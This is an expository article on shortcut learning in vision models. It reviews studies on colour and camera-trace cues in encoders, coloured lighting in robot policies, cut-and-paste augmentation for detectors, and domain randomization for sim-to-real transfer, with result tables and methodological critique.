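Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each version. As p rose, accuracy improved on test images with the same correlation and fell on images with randomly assigned cues, most steeply for the square and the colour cast. They also showed the network either the object on a plain background or the cue with no object. At p = 0.5, the network trained with colour casts relied mostly on the clothing, but at 0.95 it tended to rely more on the cast.

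The team then tried to correct the networks using masks that marked the clothing. The best method added copies of the training images in which a plain colour replaced everything outside the clothing. It raised accuracy on randomly assigned cues by up to 4.8 points on average, with the clearest gains for squares and for strongly correlated backgrounds. Gains for the colour cast were smaller and less consistent, as the formula for L and R would predict, because the clothing in these copies is still tinted. Methods that pushed the network's explanations towards the clothing gained at most 1.6 points on average.

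Gowda and colleagues gave each of the ten classes in their Tinted-CIFAR10 its own tint, so that tint and class were perfectly correlated. An ordinary network scored 16.45% on it, compared with 94.84% on the untinted version and 10% for guessing. The tint must have been missing or misleading in the test, because a network that could still use it would have scored far higher. The two forms of language guidance the team studied raised the score only to 18.24% and 18.51%.

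Unfamiliar colours might account for some of that collapse, just as unfamiliar scenery lowered the accuracy of networks trained on birds against plain grey backgrounds. This explanation is less likely for the clothing test, because its random colour casts are the same ones the network saw in training, only on different classes.

### Traces that people cannot see

Branwen argues that a modern network is unlikely to rely on overall brightness, because engineers usually standardise pixel values and randomly vary the colours of training images, and because large collections mix pictures from so many people and cameras that no simple shortcut works for many classes at once. Two studies of camera traces support the point about varying colours but cast doubt on the one about large collections.

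Both studies examine encoders, the part of a vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers for later steps. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, including versions of CLIP, ImageNet classifiers and models trained on unlabelled images, such as DINOv2. They collected photographs whose files recorded the camera and its settings, then masked the central 95% of each image, which left too little for an encoder to recognise the subject. They then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the camera's maker from the encoder's output.

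There were nine camera makers, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier scored above 20% with every CLIP-type encoder and above 30% with some. No photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could not have succeeded by recognising one person's style.

An encoder might carry this information without doing worse at its main task. To test this, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner in a collection. In one condition, all the candidates came from the other type of camera, so camera type gave no clue. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates instead came from the same type of camera as the query, and one fell from a nearly perfect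 score to below 85%.

### Where the camera traces come from

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose in *Invisible Shortcuts* that models trained on object names or captions learn about cameras through an ordinary shortcut, because people photograph different subjects with different settings. In a large set of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time. These settings leave faint marks in the pixels, which give a clue to the subject.

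They first compared encoders trained on two versions of ImageNet, one with 1,000 classes and a larger one with about 21,000. In both versions, an image's class was only weakly linked to its JPEG compression settings. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.047 for the smaller version and 0.067 for the larger. Across four network designs, the encoders trained on the larger version carried more information about cameras and file processing, and that information interfered more with recognition. This comparison alone is only suggestive, because the two versions also differ in other ways and the training recipes differed too.

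In the next experiment, Stojnić and colleagues directly controlled the link between class and JPEG setting. They defined 22 fairly high-quality JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed each training image with either its class's setting or a random one, and varied how often they used the class's setting. As they used it more often, ResNet-50 networks became better at revealing the JPEG setting and worse at recognising ordinary test images. When they always used it, the network's features separated two sample classes poorly but separated their JPEG settings well.

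These networks also became more sensitive to traces that the experimenters had not tied to the class, such as those left by resizing or by a particular make of camera. An ordinary network picks up such traces in its early layers and partly discards them in the deeper ones, but the network trained with a strong link between JPEG compression and class kept them through all its layers.

The third experiment used real camera settings. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which the link between topic and settings was strong, natural or weak (Cramér's V of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166), and trained CLIP-style models on each. Compared with the natural set, camera type interfered more with the predictions of models trained on the strong set and tended to interfere less with those of models trained on the weak set. The weak set also gave the best recognition. How well the models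 revealed the camera settings followed no clear pattern, so the evidence that the link increases reliance on camera traces comes from the interference results.

They then compared two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. One adds random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur during training. The other adds a layer to the trained model. This layer learns to hide the JPEG setting from a small network trained to detect it. The last column gives the difference between the two versions of the photo-matching test.

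| Remedy | ImageNet accuracy | Camera maker identified | Difference due to camera type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 23.8% | 3.5 points |
| Colour changes, greyscale and blur | 77.3% | 21.4% | 1.6 points |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 19.4% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 76.5% | 18.9% | 1.6 points |

Either remedy costs about one point of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The extra augmentation also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

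The added layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced interference from the camera type. Li and colleagues found the opposite with backgrounds and second objects, where suppressing one cue strengthened the other. The results may differ because compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave fine pixel patterns that the same features detect, while a background and a second object, such as a forest road and a cow, have little in common.

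For most uses the effect is small. A difference of 3.5 points appears only when every wrong candidate shares the query's type of camera. When Ramos and colleagues assigned processing settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than with uniform settings. The risk is greater in a collection like Dietterich's insects, where each class comes from its own session.

### A robot under coloured lamps

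Robots also perform worse when the lighting changes. *R3D* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that uses a point cloud, a set of points in space measured by depth cameras. Each point has three coordinates and a colour. The coordinates should depend much less on the colour of the lamps than an ordinary image does.

ZDNet Korea reports the policy's results on a real arm with two depth cameras. The arm had to put a kettle on a stove, open a drawer and fold a towel, first in ordinary light and then under disco lights that kept changing colour. The figures are average success rates. ManiFlow and DP3 are earlier policies that use point clouds, and Pi0 is a vision-language-action model that uses ordinary camera images.

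| Policy | Ordinary light | Changing coloured light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R3D | 68.7% | 58.7% |
| Pi0 | 52.0% | not given |
| ManiFlow | 47.3% | 40.7% |
| DP3 | not given | 30.7% |

These figures are second-hand, from an article written with the help of language models. The article also attributes some failures to batch normalisation, a standard training technique, but Hong and colleagues trace those failures to a software bug, so there is reason to treat the figures with some caution.

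If they are right, R3D was the best policy under both kinds of light but not the least affected by the change. It lost 10.0 points and ManiFlow lost 6.6, or about 15% and 14% of their successes in ordinary light. R3D's lead under the disco lights therefore seems to come from being a better policy overall. The results don't show whether depth helped, because there is no coloured-light figure for Pi0.

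R3D's training randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the points. In Hong and colleagues' simulated tests on six tasks, average success was 61.0% with no augmentation, 69.7% with colour changes alone and 77.0% with all their augmentations. Randomly deleting points, which does not alter colour, gave 69.8%. Much of the benefit of colour changes may therefore come from reducing overfitting in general rather than sensitivity to light in particular.

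The disco test also doesn't establish a shortcut, because the unfamiliar colours alone could explain the drop.

### Shadows

In two versions of the tank story, the model relies on shadows. The cue in the Dreyfus version is whether there are any shadows. In the other, it is their angle, because the photographer took the pictures with tanks in the morning and the ones without tanks in the afternoon. Both shortcuts are plausible, but the stories are not evidence that models use them. None of the experiments on colour, cameras and coloured lamps varied shadows alone, so they cannot show how much a model relies on shadows.

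A proper test would keep the object, camera and overall brightness fixed and move only the lamp or whatever blocks it. It would also have to allow for shadows sometimes being useful. The shadow under a cup helps show whether the cup is standing on the table or hanging above it, so a model that ignored all shadows would lose this information.

### A lighting shortcut is not the same as darkness

A model can also fail in poor light because the picture no longer shows the object clearly. Suppose an animal differs from the bush behind it by 40 units of brightness in daylight, and the camera's sensor adds random noise of about 2 units. With a hundredth of the light, the difference shrinks to 0.4 units. If the noise stays at 2, it hides the animal. Brightening the picture afterwards multiplies the noise along with the difference, so the animal stays hidden.

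A model with a lighting shortcut gives too much weight to the light even when the object is clearly visible. A model can also fail because darkness hides the object's detail. To tell these failures apart, one can test the model on well-lit objects under the lighting that another class had in training. If the model predicts that other class, it has a shortcut. If darkness is the cause, errors should increase as detail disappears, and people looking at the same pictures should begin to fail too.

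Both failures can occur in the same picture. Camera traps often take infrared images at night, so a model could learn to treat the infrared look as a clue that the species is nocturnal. The same images also hide markings that would identify the animal. Coloured lamps can have a similar effect. Under pure red light, the blue and green channels record nothing, so a red towel on a white table may almost vanish.

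### Comparing the remedies

Recording at several times of day and with several cameras fully prevents a lighting shortcut only if every class gets the same mixture. Suppose a photographer takes 50 tank pictures in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, but takes all 100 pictures of empty forest in the afternoon. A rule that labels every morning picture a tank and every afternoon picture empty would be right 75% of the time. If both classes were split evenly, it would be right 50% of the time. Dietterich draws a similar lesson from the insects and recommends randomising the order of recording, even when no one knows which cue might cause trouble.

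The best evidence for this remedy comes from the experiment on captioned web images, where a weaker link between topic and camera settings tended to reduce the interference. But that experiment selected from existing photographs and did not test a new recording plan.

Colour augmentation alters existing pictures, which takes less work than taking new ones. The changes must be at least about as large as the colour differences between classes. If one class is 20% redder than another, random changes of 5% leave most of that difference in place. Altering the colours of a whole image doesn't move its shadows or restore detail lost in the dark. Developers who train robots in simulation can vary the simulated lamps directly.

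Depth sensing gives more protection against changes in lighting, because a kettle's shape doesn't change with the colour of the lamp. But a policy gets the full benefit only if it ignores colour, and then it can't tell a red cup from a blue one of the same shape. Colour augmentation has a milder version of this problem, since strong enough changes would teach a model to ignore colour even when the instruction refers to the red cup.

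## Kitchen objects pasted into cluttered scenes

Colour augmentation changes the lighting in a photograph but not the background. To change the background, a developer can cut the object out and paste it into another scene. Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) did it in *Cut, Paste and Learn* to train detectors for particular household products, such as one brand of rice, without photographing them in many homes.

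Instance detection means finding a particular object, such as your own cup, rather than any cup. The web has few pictures of your cup, so the usual way to train an instance detector is to photograph the cup in many places and draw a box around it in every picture.

### How the training scenes are made

Dwibedi and colleagues replace most of that work with a program:

1. Collect photographs of each object from many angles. The team used BigBIRD, an existing collection with 600 pictures per object, taken by five cameras.
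2. Cut the object out. A network labels each pixel as object or background.
3. Pick a background at random from 1,548 photographs of indoor scenes.
4. Paste in several objects at random positions and sizes, tilted by up to 30 degrees. They may overlap or run off the frame, as long as a quarter of each object's box stays inside it.
5. Add distractors, which are other products that the detector should ignore.
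6. Save three versions of the scene, each with the pasted edges treated differently.

The program records where it pastes each object, so nobody has to draw bounding boxes by hand. The team made about 6,000 images of 33 products and used them to fine-tune Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that Beery and colleagues trained on camera-trap pictures.

The program does not check whether a scene makes sense, so a cereal box may float near the ceiling. Dwibedi and colleagues argue that such detectors depend mostly on the region around an object, and that only this region needs to look real.

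### The pasted edge as a shortcut

Random backgrounds break the link between a product and its room, but pasting often leaves a rim of the old background or an abrupt change in sharpness at the product's outline. Without pasted distractors, these edges appear only around target objects. A detector could therefore find the targets by looking for pasted edges, and would then fail on real photographs, which have none. It would still have to learn something about the products to tell them apart, because the edges show only where an object is.

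Distractors weaken this shortcut because they have pasted edges too. If a scene contains as many distractors as targets, a pasted edge marks a target only half the time.

The three versions of each scene make pasted edges even less useful as a shortcut. All three show the same objects in the same places on the same background, but the program leaves the edges unchanged in one, blurs them in another, and applies Poisson blending in the third, which adjusts the object's colours so that they run smoothly into the background. The correct boxes are identical in all three, so a rule that depends on one kind of edge misses the objects in the other two versions.

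To measure what each step contributed, the team tested detectors on 11 products in real photographs from the GMU Kitchen dataset, which covers nine kitchens. None of its images went into the pasted scenes. The scores are mean average precision.

| Pasted training scenes | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges only | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending only | 58.4 |
| A mixture of edge treatments | 72.4 |
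| Each scene repeated with different edges (the full recipe without distractors) | 73.7 |
| Full recipe without varied 3D views | 68.3 |
| Full recipe without tilting | 69.7 |
| Full recipe without objects running off the frame | 71.8 |
| Full recipe without overlaps | 63.1 |
| Full recipe with distractors | 76.2 |

Varying the edges helped more than smoothing them. Poisson blending alone was worse than no blending, perhaps because it recolours the product. For the brand of rice, the score fell from 57.7 to 20.7.

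Distractors added 2.5 points overall, but the score for one sauce fell by more than 10. They also make the scenes more cluttered, like real kitchens, so the pasted edges may not explain all of the gain. A more direct test for the shortcut would be to paste an empty piece of one background onto another and see whether the detector reports an object there.

Removing the varied 3D views lowered performance by 5.4 points. The test only compared results with and without those views, so it does not show how many of the 600 photographs a detector needs.

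### Adding real photographs

A detector trained on real photographs from six of the GMU kitchens and tested on the other three scored 86.3, about 10 points more than the best detector trained only on pasted scenes. Training on both kinds of image raised the score to 88.8. In the ImageNet-9 experiments, training only on pasted pictures also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Dwibedi and colleagues also tested the detectors on the Active Vision dataset, which none of them had trained on. It has 17,556 images of nine other scenes and shares six products with the GMU kitchens.

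| Share of real GMU photographs used | Real only | Real and pasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 36.5 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 43.2 |
| 40% | 38.2 | 50.8 |
| 70% | 39.4 | 50.6 |
| 100% | 41.9 | 51.1 |

A detector trained on the pasted scenes and a tenth of the real photographs performed better than one trained on all the real photographs alone. With the pasted scenes included, going from 40% to 100% of the real photographs made almost no difference. The detector trained on real photographs consistently missed products seen from angles that were rare in its training set. Even people who set out to photograph a product in varied ways had favoured some angles.

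The detector trained only on pasted scenes transferred no better than the one trained only on real photographs. On the six shared products, each scored about half as high on Active Vision as in the GMU kitchens. The detector trained on both kinds of image scored about two fifths lower on Active Vision than in the GMU kitchens.

### Why hiding parts of an object helps

Overlaps made a difference of 10.6 points, the largest of any single step. A detector can recognise a cereal box by its logo, its colours or its picture of a bowl. If every training image shows all three, the detector may learn only the logo because of the starvation effect, in which learning a simple cue keeps a model from learning others.

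If random overlaps hide each of these parts in 30% of the images, independently of the others, a detector that uses only the logo misses 30% of the boxes. A detector that can use any of the three parts misses a box only when all of them are hidden, which happens in 0.3³ = 2.7% of images. Because no single part is always visible, training favours a detector that can use several.

Random erasing hides parts of objects without using cut-outs. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) gave each training image a 50% chance of having a rectangle of random size, shape and position filled with random pixel values. This lowered a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 photographs from 5.17% to 4.31%. When they covered half of each test image in the same way, the error was 56.36% for the model trained with random erasing and 75.04% for the one trained without it. This test favours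 the method because the test rectangles look just like the training ones. A hand or a box has its own outline and texture, so overlapping pasted objects are closer to the occlusion found in a kitchen.

Zhong and colleagues also tried random erasing on a detector, using the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs of everyday objects. Mean average precision rose from 69.1 to 70.5 when they erased rectangles anywhere in the image, to 71.0 when they erased them inside the objects' boxes, and to 71.5 when they did both. Rectangles that appear only inside boxes could mark objects, much as pasted edges do. Erasing elsewhere as well would weaken that clue, but the half-point gain from doing so is too small to confirm this.

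Hiding parts of an object helps only if whatever hides them is unrelated to the class. Suppose a team photographs mugs in use, with a hand covering part of the mug in 60% of the pictures, and bowls on a shelf, with a hand in only 10%. Seeing a hand then multiplies the odds of "mug" over "bowl" by six, so the hand becomes a cue. Random overlaps and random erasing avoid this because the program chooses them without regard to the class. But random erasing would not fix the mug photographs, since it would sometimes hide the mug and leave the hand.

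### Random or plausible places

Dwibedi and colleagues compared their scenes, which place objects at random, with scenes from a method that puts objects on flat surfaces such as table tops. In the GMU kitchens, a detector trained on the random scenes scored 76.2, while one trained on the flat-surface scenes scored 51.7. The two methods also used different background photographs, so placement may not explain the difference.

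Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, found the opposite for ordinary categories such as boats and tables. They trained a separate detector for each of 20 categories on 1,464 photographs. Average precision was 58.0 without pasting and 56.9 with objects pasted at random. Precision for tables fell from 61.0 to 45.3, but it rose for birds, which appear in many settings.

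They then trained a second network to predict which category belongs in a blanked-out box from its surroundings alone. It scored 200 candidate boxes per photograph, and the program pasted objects only where a category scored above 0.8. This raised the average to 62.0. When one detector learned all 20 categories together, which gave it far more labelled objects to learn from, the gain over no pasting was only 1.3 points.

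Dvornik and colleagues also tested whether pasted edges caused the poor results of random placement. When they replaced every real example in five categories with one pasted onto a random background, average precision fell from 50.7 to 33.8. (The 50.7 is the mean of the five scores in their table, which prints a lower average.) When they instead enlarged each object slightly and pasted it back in its original place, the average was 51.6. Both versions had pasted edges, so the wrong surroundings caused most of the drop.

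This is good evidence that context helps when it is reliable. The test photographs show boats on water and aeroplanes in the sky, as the training photographs do. Plausible placement preserves these pairings, along with any shortcut that relies on them. Testing whether plausible placement also helps when the pairings break would require unusual scenes, such as boats in car parks. *Context in object detection*, a 2025 review, says that realistic placement improves recognition across diverse environments, but accuracy on photographs with the usual pairings is weak support for that claim.

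Random placement can also work for ordinary categories. In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) pasted random objects from one photograph into another, using the 118,000 training photographs in COCO. They estimate that 46.8% of the pasted images combined an indoor scene with an outdoor one. Average precision for boxes still rose by a mean of 1.3 points across seven models, and by 4.8 points in a test with only a tenth of the photographs.

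Part of the difference may come from how many real examples remained in their usual surroundings. Dvornik and colleagues had only 87 photographs of birds, for example, and pasted birds into about half of the roughly 1,400 others. Each pass through the data included about eight times as many pictures with pasted birds as with real ones. A bird detector can tolerate that mixture, but a table detector trained on a similar one would mostly see tables in the wrong place. Ghiasi and colleagues pasted objects into photographs that still contained their own labelled objects. They also had far more photographs, so this explanation needs a test that varies only the share of pasted objects.

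How much a detector needs context also depends on the task. A particular cereal box always has the same printing, so a detector can recognise it without context. Tables vary much more, and a table half hidden by plates may be hard to recognise without the dining room around it.

The mixture may also explain why Ghiasi and colleagues got the same score, 50.0, with and without blending. Every target in the kitchen ablation had a pasted edge, but many targets in the COCO images did not, so the edge was an unreliable cue even without blending.

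Srivastava, Grah and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Bg-Mix* with electron-microscope pictures of viruses, where hard edges did slightly better than blurred ones. They altered about half of the training images. Each picture contains only one kind of virus, so a model could use the background to identify it. When the viruses stayed in their original positions, backgrounds from any class raised the score by 2.0 points on average, and backgrounds from the same class raised it by 1.2. At random positions, the gains were about 0.4 and 0.6, so position mattered more than whether the background came from the same class.

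### Generated backgrounds

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by text or another image. It can produce a new background instead of reusing a photograph. In *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025) extract the outlines of an arrangement of cut-out objects. The diffusion model then generates a scene that follows these outlines and resembles a reference photograph. Its versions of the objects are often nonsensical, so the program pastes the original cut-outs over them and adjusts the colours to match.

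They compared this with ordinary cut-and-paste for toy cars, cans, snack boxes and ramen boxes. The test videos showed individual objects that the detectors had not seen in training. The table gives mean average precision for detectors trained on a single kind of image.

| Training images | Real frames | Cut-and-paste | Generated backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 3.7 | 35 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 34 | 42 |
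| 5,000 | 41 | 38 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 39 | 41 |

Generated backgrounds beat cut-and-paste by 2 to 8 points at every dataset size Agarwal and colleagues tested. Making more images of either kind helped little, and both methods scored slightly lower with 20,000 images than with 200. The extra images showed the same 22 training objects, which fits the earlier finding that more data of the same kind does not stop a model from relying on a shortcut.

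The advantage of generated backgrounds shrank as the detectors were further trained on real frames, from 4.9 points with 2.5% of the frames to 2.1 points with 10%. When objects were occluded, ordinary cut-and-paste did better than generated backgrounds on average across different amounts of overlap, and a method that rendered three-dimensional models of the objects did best.

The diffusion pipeline also matches the objects' colours to the scene, which could account for some of the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new scenery. Both methods took their background or reference pictures from other videos in the same dataset as the test, so the results are weak evidence of how well either would work in homes that look different. Cut-and-paste was also roughly ten times as fast as the diffusion method, making about 25 images a second.

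Generating the object itself is riskier. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) notes that earlier methods could produce more than one object where the label allowed for one, and that their outlines were often poor. But generation can work for simple objects. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) generates traffic signs with lighting, blur and noise that match the street photograph. Its largest lead over the better of two copy-and-paste methods was 9.6 points of average precision, with a fifth of the training data. Copy-and-paste still achieved most of the improvement over real photographs alone.

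## A tabletop detector trained only in simulation

A simulator draws each image from a three-dimensional model of the scene, so it can change the direction of the light on an object and show the object from new angles. A program that pastes cut-out photographs into new scenes is limited to the lighting and angles in those photographs. Both label each image automatically. The drawback of simulation is the reality gap, the loss of performance when a network trained on simulated images is used on real ones. For example, if every simulated table is the same flat grey, the network may come to depend on that grey.

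Domain randomization can narrow this gap without making the simulation look real. Engineers randomly vary the textures, lights, camera and distractors during training, so that a real scene looks to the network like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network that finds a simple object on a table from a single webcam image. To their knowledge, nobody had previously controlled a robot with a network trained only on simulated colour images.

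Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the training objective as an average over simulator settings ξ as well as over images x:

R(w) = E_ξ [ E_{x|ξ} [ ℓ(y, f_w(x)) ] ].

Here E means the average, and ξ stands for everything the engineers vary, such as textures and camera position. A rule that works only under some settings has a high loss under the others, so training favours rules that work under all of them.

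### What the simulator varied

The network of Tobin and colleagues takes an image of 224×224 pixels and outputs the target object's coordinates on the table, where most detectors would output a box. The team trained a separate network for each of eight shapes, including a cone, a cube and a pyramid. For every training image, the simulator chose these features at random:

- the number of distractors on the table, from 0 to 10, and their shapes
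- the position and texture of every object
- the textures of the table, floor, robot and backdrop
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the number of lights, their positions and angles, and how they produce shiny highlights
- the type and amount of noise added to the image.

Each texture was a flat colour, a gradient between two colours or a checked pattern of two colours. The camera moved within a 10×5×10 cm box around the real camera's approximate position, and its aim varied by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in each direction. The height of the table stayed fixed.

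### Why random colours leave shape and size

Suppose the target is red in every training image, while only one distractor in ten is red. A red surface then adds ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30 to the log-odds that an object is the target. If the simulator instead draws every object's colour from the same distribution, red is equally likely on a target and on a distractor, so it adds ln 1 = 0.

The checked patterns and the textures of the table and floor also carry no information about which object is the target. Only the target's shape and size stay the same from image to image, so the network has to use them to tell it apart from the distractors. If there are no distractors on the table, however, the network can look for anything that is not table.

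### Accuracy on a real table

Tobin and colleagues tested the networks on 480 webcam images, 60 for each shape. The object was alone in a third of the images, had distractors around it in another third, and was also partly hidden by another object in the rest. The team did not control the lighting, and the images show tape and wires on the floor.

The average error was about 1.5 cm. For individual shapes and conditions it ranged from 0.6 cm to 3.2 cm, with the largest error for a partly hidden tetrahedron. These figures come from the best of several networks trained with different settings, so they may slightly understate the error.

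The team expected to need a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Pretraining helped when there were few simulated images, but with many, a network trained from random weights did nearly as well.

They then connected two of their most accurate networks to a robot arm. A network located the object, and standard software planned the movement. The robot picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered scenes, some with objects of the same colour close together. In another test, it picked up a can of Spam in 9 of 10 attempts, although none of the food items around the can had appeared in the network's training data.

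### Removing one kind of variation at a time

Tobin and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 images, leaving out one variation at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the average error on real images, in centimetres.

| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything varied | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
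| No camera variation | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distractors out of training hardly affected the error on a lone object but quadrupled it on cluttered tables. This suggests the network had learned to find any object on the table, regardless of its shape. If such a network predicted a position halfway between the target and a distractor 15 cm away, its error would be 7.5 cm. The researchers did not report where the wrong predictions fell, so this explanation is a guess. The partly hidden objects also had another object beside them, which probably accounts for most of the rise in their error to 7.4 cm.

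Varying the camera discourages a different shortcut. When the camera never moves, each pixel corresponds to one spot on the table, so a network can convert pixel positions directly into centimetres. This conversion becomes inaccurate if the real camera is slightly out of place. At 90 cm, tilting the camera by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) shifts the apparent position by about 0.9 cm.

In a separate test with 10,000 images, accuracy fell sharply when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000. Extra images with the same textures added little, as did extra camera-trap pictures from the same places. The simulator reused the lighting along with the textures, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

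Each variation therefore protects mainly against its own kind of change. Training with distractors protects against clutter, and varying the camera protects against a misplaced camera. Adding noise made almost no difference.

The test was limited to one camera position for all 480 real images, so the results do not show whether the network would work from the other side of the table. The objects were simple solids, and the network did not estimate their orientation. The error was three to five times as large on the real table as on simulated images, where it was 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

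### Better rendering and the type of variation

Better images might close more of that gap. Alghonaim and Johns (2020) compared eight levels of image quality in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*. At each level, they trained networks on 30,000 images for each of four shapes to estimate an object's orientation and its position relative to the camera. The colours of the object and background were known in advance, and there were no distractors. The table shows four of the eight levels.

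| Simulated images | Error across the image | Error in distance | Error in angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No directional lights or shadows | 4.37 cm | 12.46 cm | 13.0° |
| Lights but no shadows | 1.44 cm | 3.44 cm | 4.6° |
| Lights and medium-quality shadows | 0.83 cm | 2.73 cm | 3.5° |
| Best shadows, smooth edges and dithering | 0.53 cm | 2.38 cm | 3.1° |

Dithering is a fine noise that hides bands of colour. Most of the improvement came from simply adding lights. Without them, every face of a cube has the same brightness, so the image shows little of its shape. Part of the apparent benefit of realism may therefore come from restoring shading that the network needs. The levels also span two rendering systems, so some steps change more than one feature.

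The best images took about three times as long to render as the crudest ones. When rendering time was limited, making a quarter of the images high quality gave a large improvement, and raising the share further had no consistent effect.

Alghonaim and Johns then tested the networks in real scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds and distractors such as a cup, a book and a candle. Training with random textures or random distractors helped, and training with both worked best. Distractors mattered more than textures for estimating position. Training images with ImageNet photographs or plain colours as backgrounds worked poorly.

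Unlike Tobin and colleagues, they kept the target's simulated colour within 10% of its real colour. The trained network could miss the target when a distractor had the same colour. In Tobin and colleagues' 2017 experiment, which used random colours, the robot could find objects close to others of the same colour. The studies differ in other ways, but one would expect this result if the network had learned to use the nearly constant colour as a shortcut.

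### An industrial detector

In *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications*, Horváth, Erdős and colleagues (2022) tried the method on ten industrial parts, several of which look alike. They trained YOLOv4, a fast detector, on 4,000 simulated images and tested it on 190 real photographs containing 920 parts. The best of three training runs reached a mean average precision of 86.32%. The table gives averages over three runs, on photographs cropped to the board the parts lay on.

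| Simulated training images | Score on real photographs |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 83.21% |
| No random textures | 74.71% |
| No added noise or blur | 60.42% |
| No textures, noise or blur | 13.81% |
| No simulated gravity | 72.20% |
| Full method, 8,000 images | 83.59% |

Removing the textures lowered the score by 8.5 points and removing the noise and blur lowered it by 22.8, but removing all three lowered it by 69.4. Each seems to partly compensate when the other is missing, perhaps because both prevent the network from relying on the perfectly clean surfaces of a rendered image. As with the two cues in UrbanCars, removing one at a time doesn't show how much they matter together. The average score on new simulated images was 99.84%, so testing in simulation would not have revealed the problem.

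With gravity on, the simulator also makes scenes more realistic by dropping the parts onto the table before drawing them, so they lie in natural positions.

A single real photograph helped more than thousands of extra simulated ones. When Horváth and colleagues trained on 2,000 simulated images and 2,000 copies of one real photograph, the best score rose to 97.38%. The average score for the bonnet, which the detector had often confused with a similar part, rose from 30.72% to 98.80%. The photograph also exposed the detector to the test conditions, so these gains are weaker evidence of how it would perform in another factory.

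Distractors also gave only limited protection. In uncropped pictures, the detector sometimes mistook brackets on the camera's frame for an L-bracket, one of the target parts. The training distractors were plain blocks, so the detector had little practice rejecting objects that closely resemble a target.

### Realistic scenes against random ones

Supporters of realism argue that simulated images should look like the real scene rather than cover every possible appearance. Random training data can match realistic data, but may take more of it. In *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, Tobin, Biewald and colleagues (2017) built meaningless objects by joining up to 15 pieces of existing 3D models, and trained a network on them to choose grasps from depth images, which record distance instead of colour. After a million training scenes, the network succeeded with 92%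 of realistic household objects in simulation, compared with 93% for a network trained on realistic shapes. With smaller training sets, realistic shapes worked significantly better.

On a real robot, a simpler version of the random-shape network grasped 24 of 30 objects. Its failures included a clear lid, which the depth camera could not measure properly, and a hammer, whose weight is unevenly spread. The simulator had probably never produced an object with parts of different densities, so the network had not learned to allow for them.

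Another approach is to scan the place where the robot will work. *GS-Playground* (2026) builds its training scenes from photographs, representing each scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. It reports that a robot could grasp a cube after training in such a scan, while policies trained in three ordinary simulators failed in all 20 of their real trials. The ordinary simulators varied the camera position and the brightness, contrast and exposure of the image, but did not use the full 2017 recipe of random textures and distractors. The robot was also tested in the scanned scene, so the test does not show how well the policy would work elsewhere.

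The largest reported advantage for realism comes from generated video. *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) gives a video model the shapes and movements from a simulation, and the video model adds realistic surfaces, lighting and backgrounds. The researchers trained the same vision-language-action model on plain simulated images, on images with random textures and lights, and on the generated videos. All three sets also varied the table height and the position of the external camera. The table gives success rates on real robots, and the main test used ten trials per task.

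| Training images | All eight tasks | Four pick-and-place tasks, with distractors | The same four, without distractors | Opening a fridge or drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain simulation | 10% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| Random textures and lights | 20% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| Generated video | 71% | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The headline comparison of 71% with 20% overstates the effect of realism. For the four pick-and-place tasks, the generated videos included distractors, while the other two training sets did not. When Huang and colleagues removed the distractors from the real table, the generated videos' lead over random textures shrank from 35 points to 10. Much of the original lead may therefore come from training with distractors, which Tobin and colleagues had already found helpful in 2017.

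The opening tasks are stronger evidence that realism helps. The robot had to find a handle whose surface looked much like the door or drawer around it, and only the policy trained on generated video ever succeeded. Random colours and patterns may not teach a network to notice the slight edges and shadows that separate such a handle from its background.

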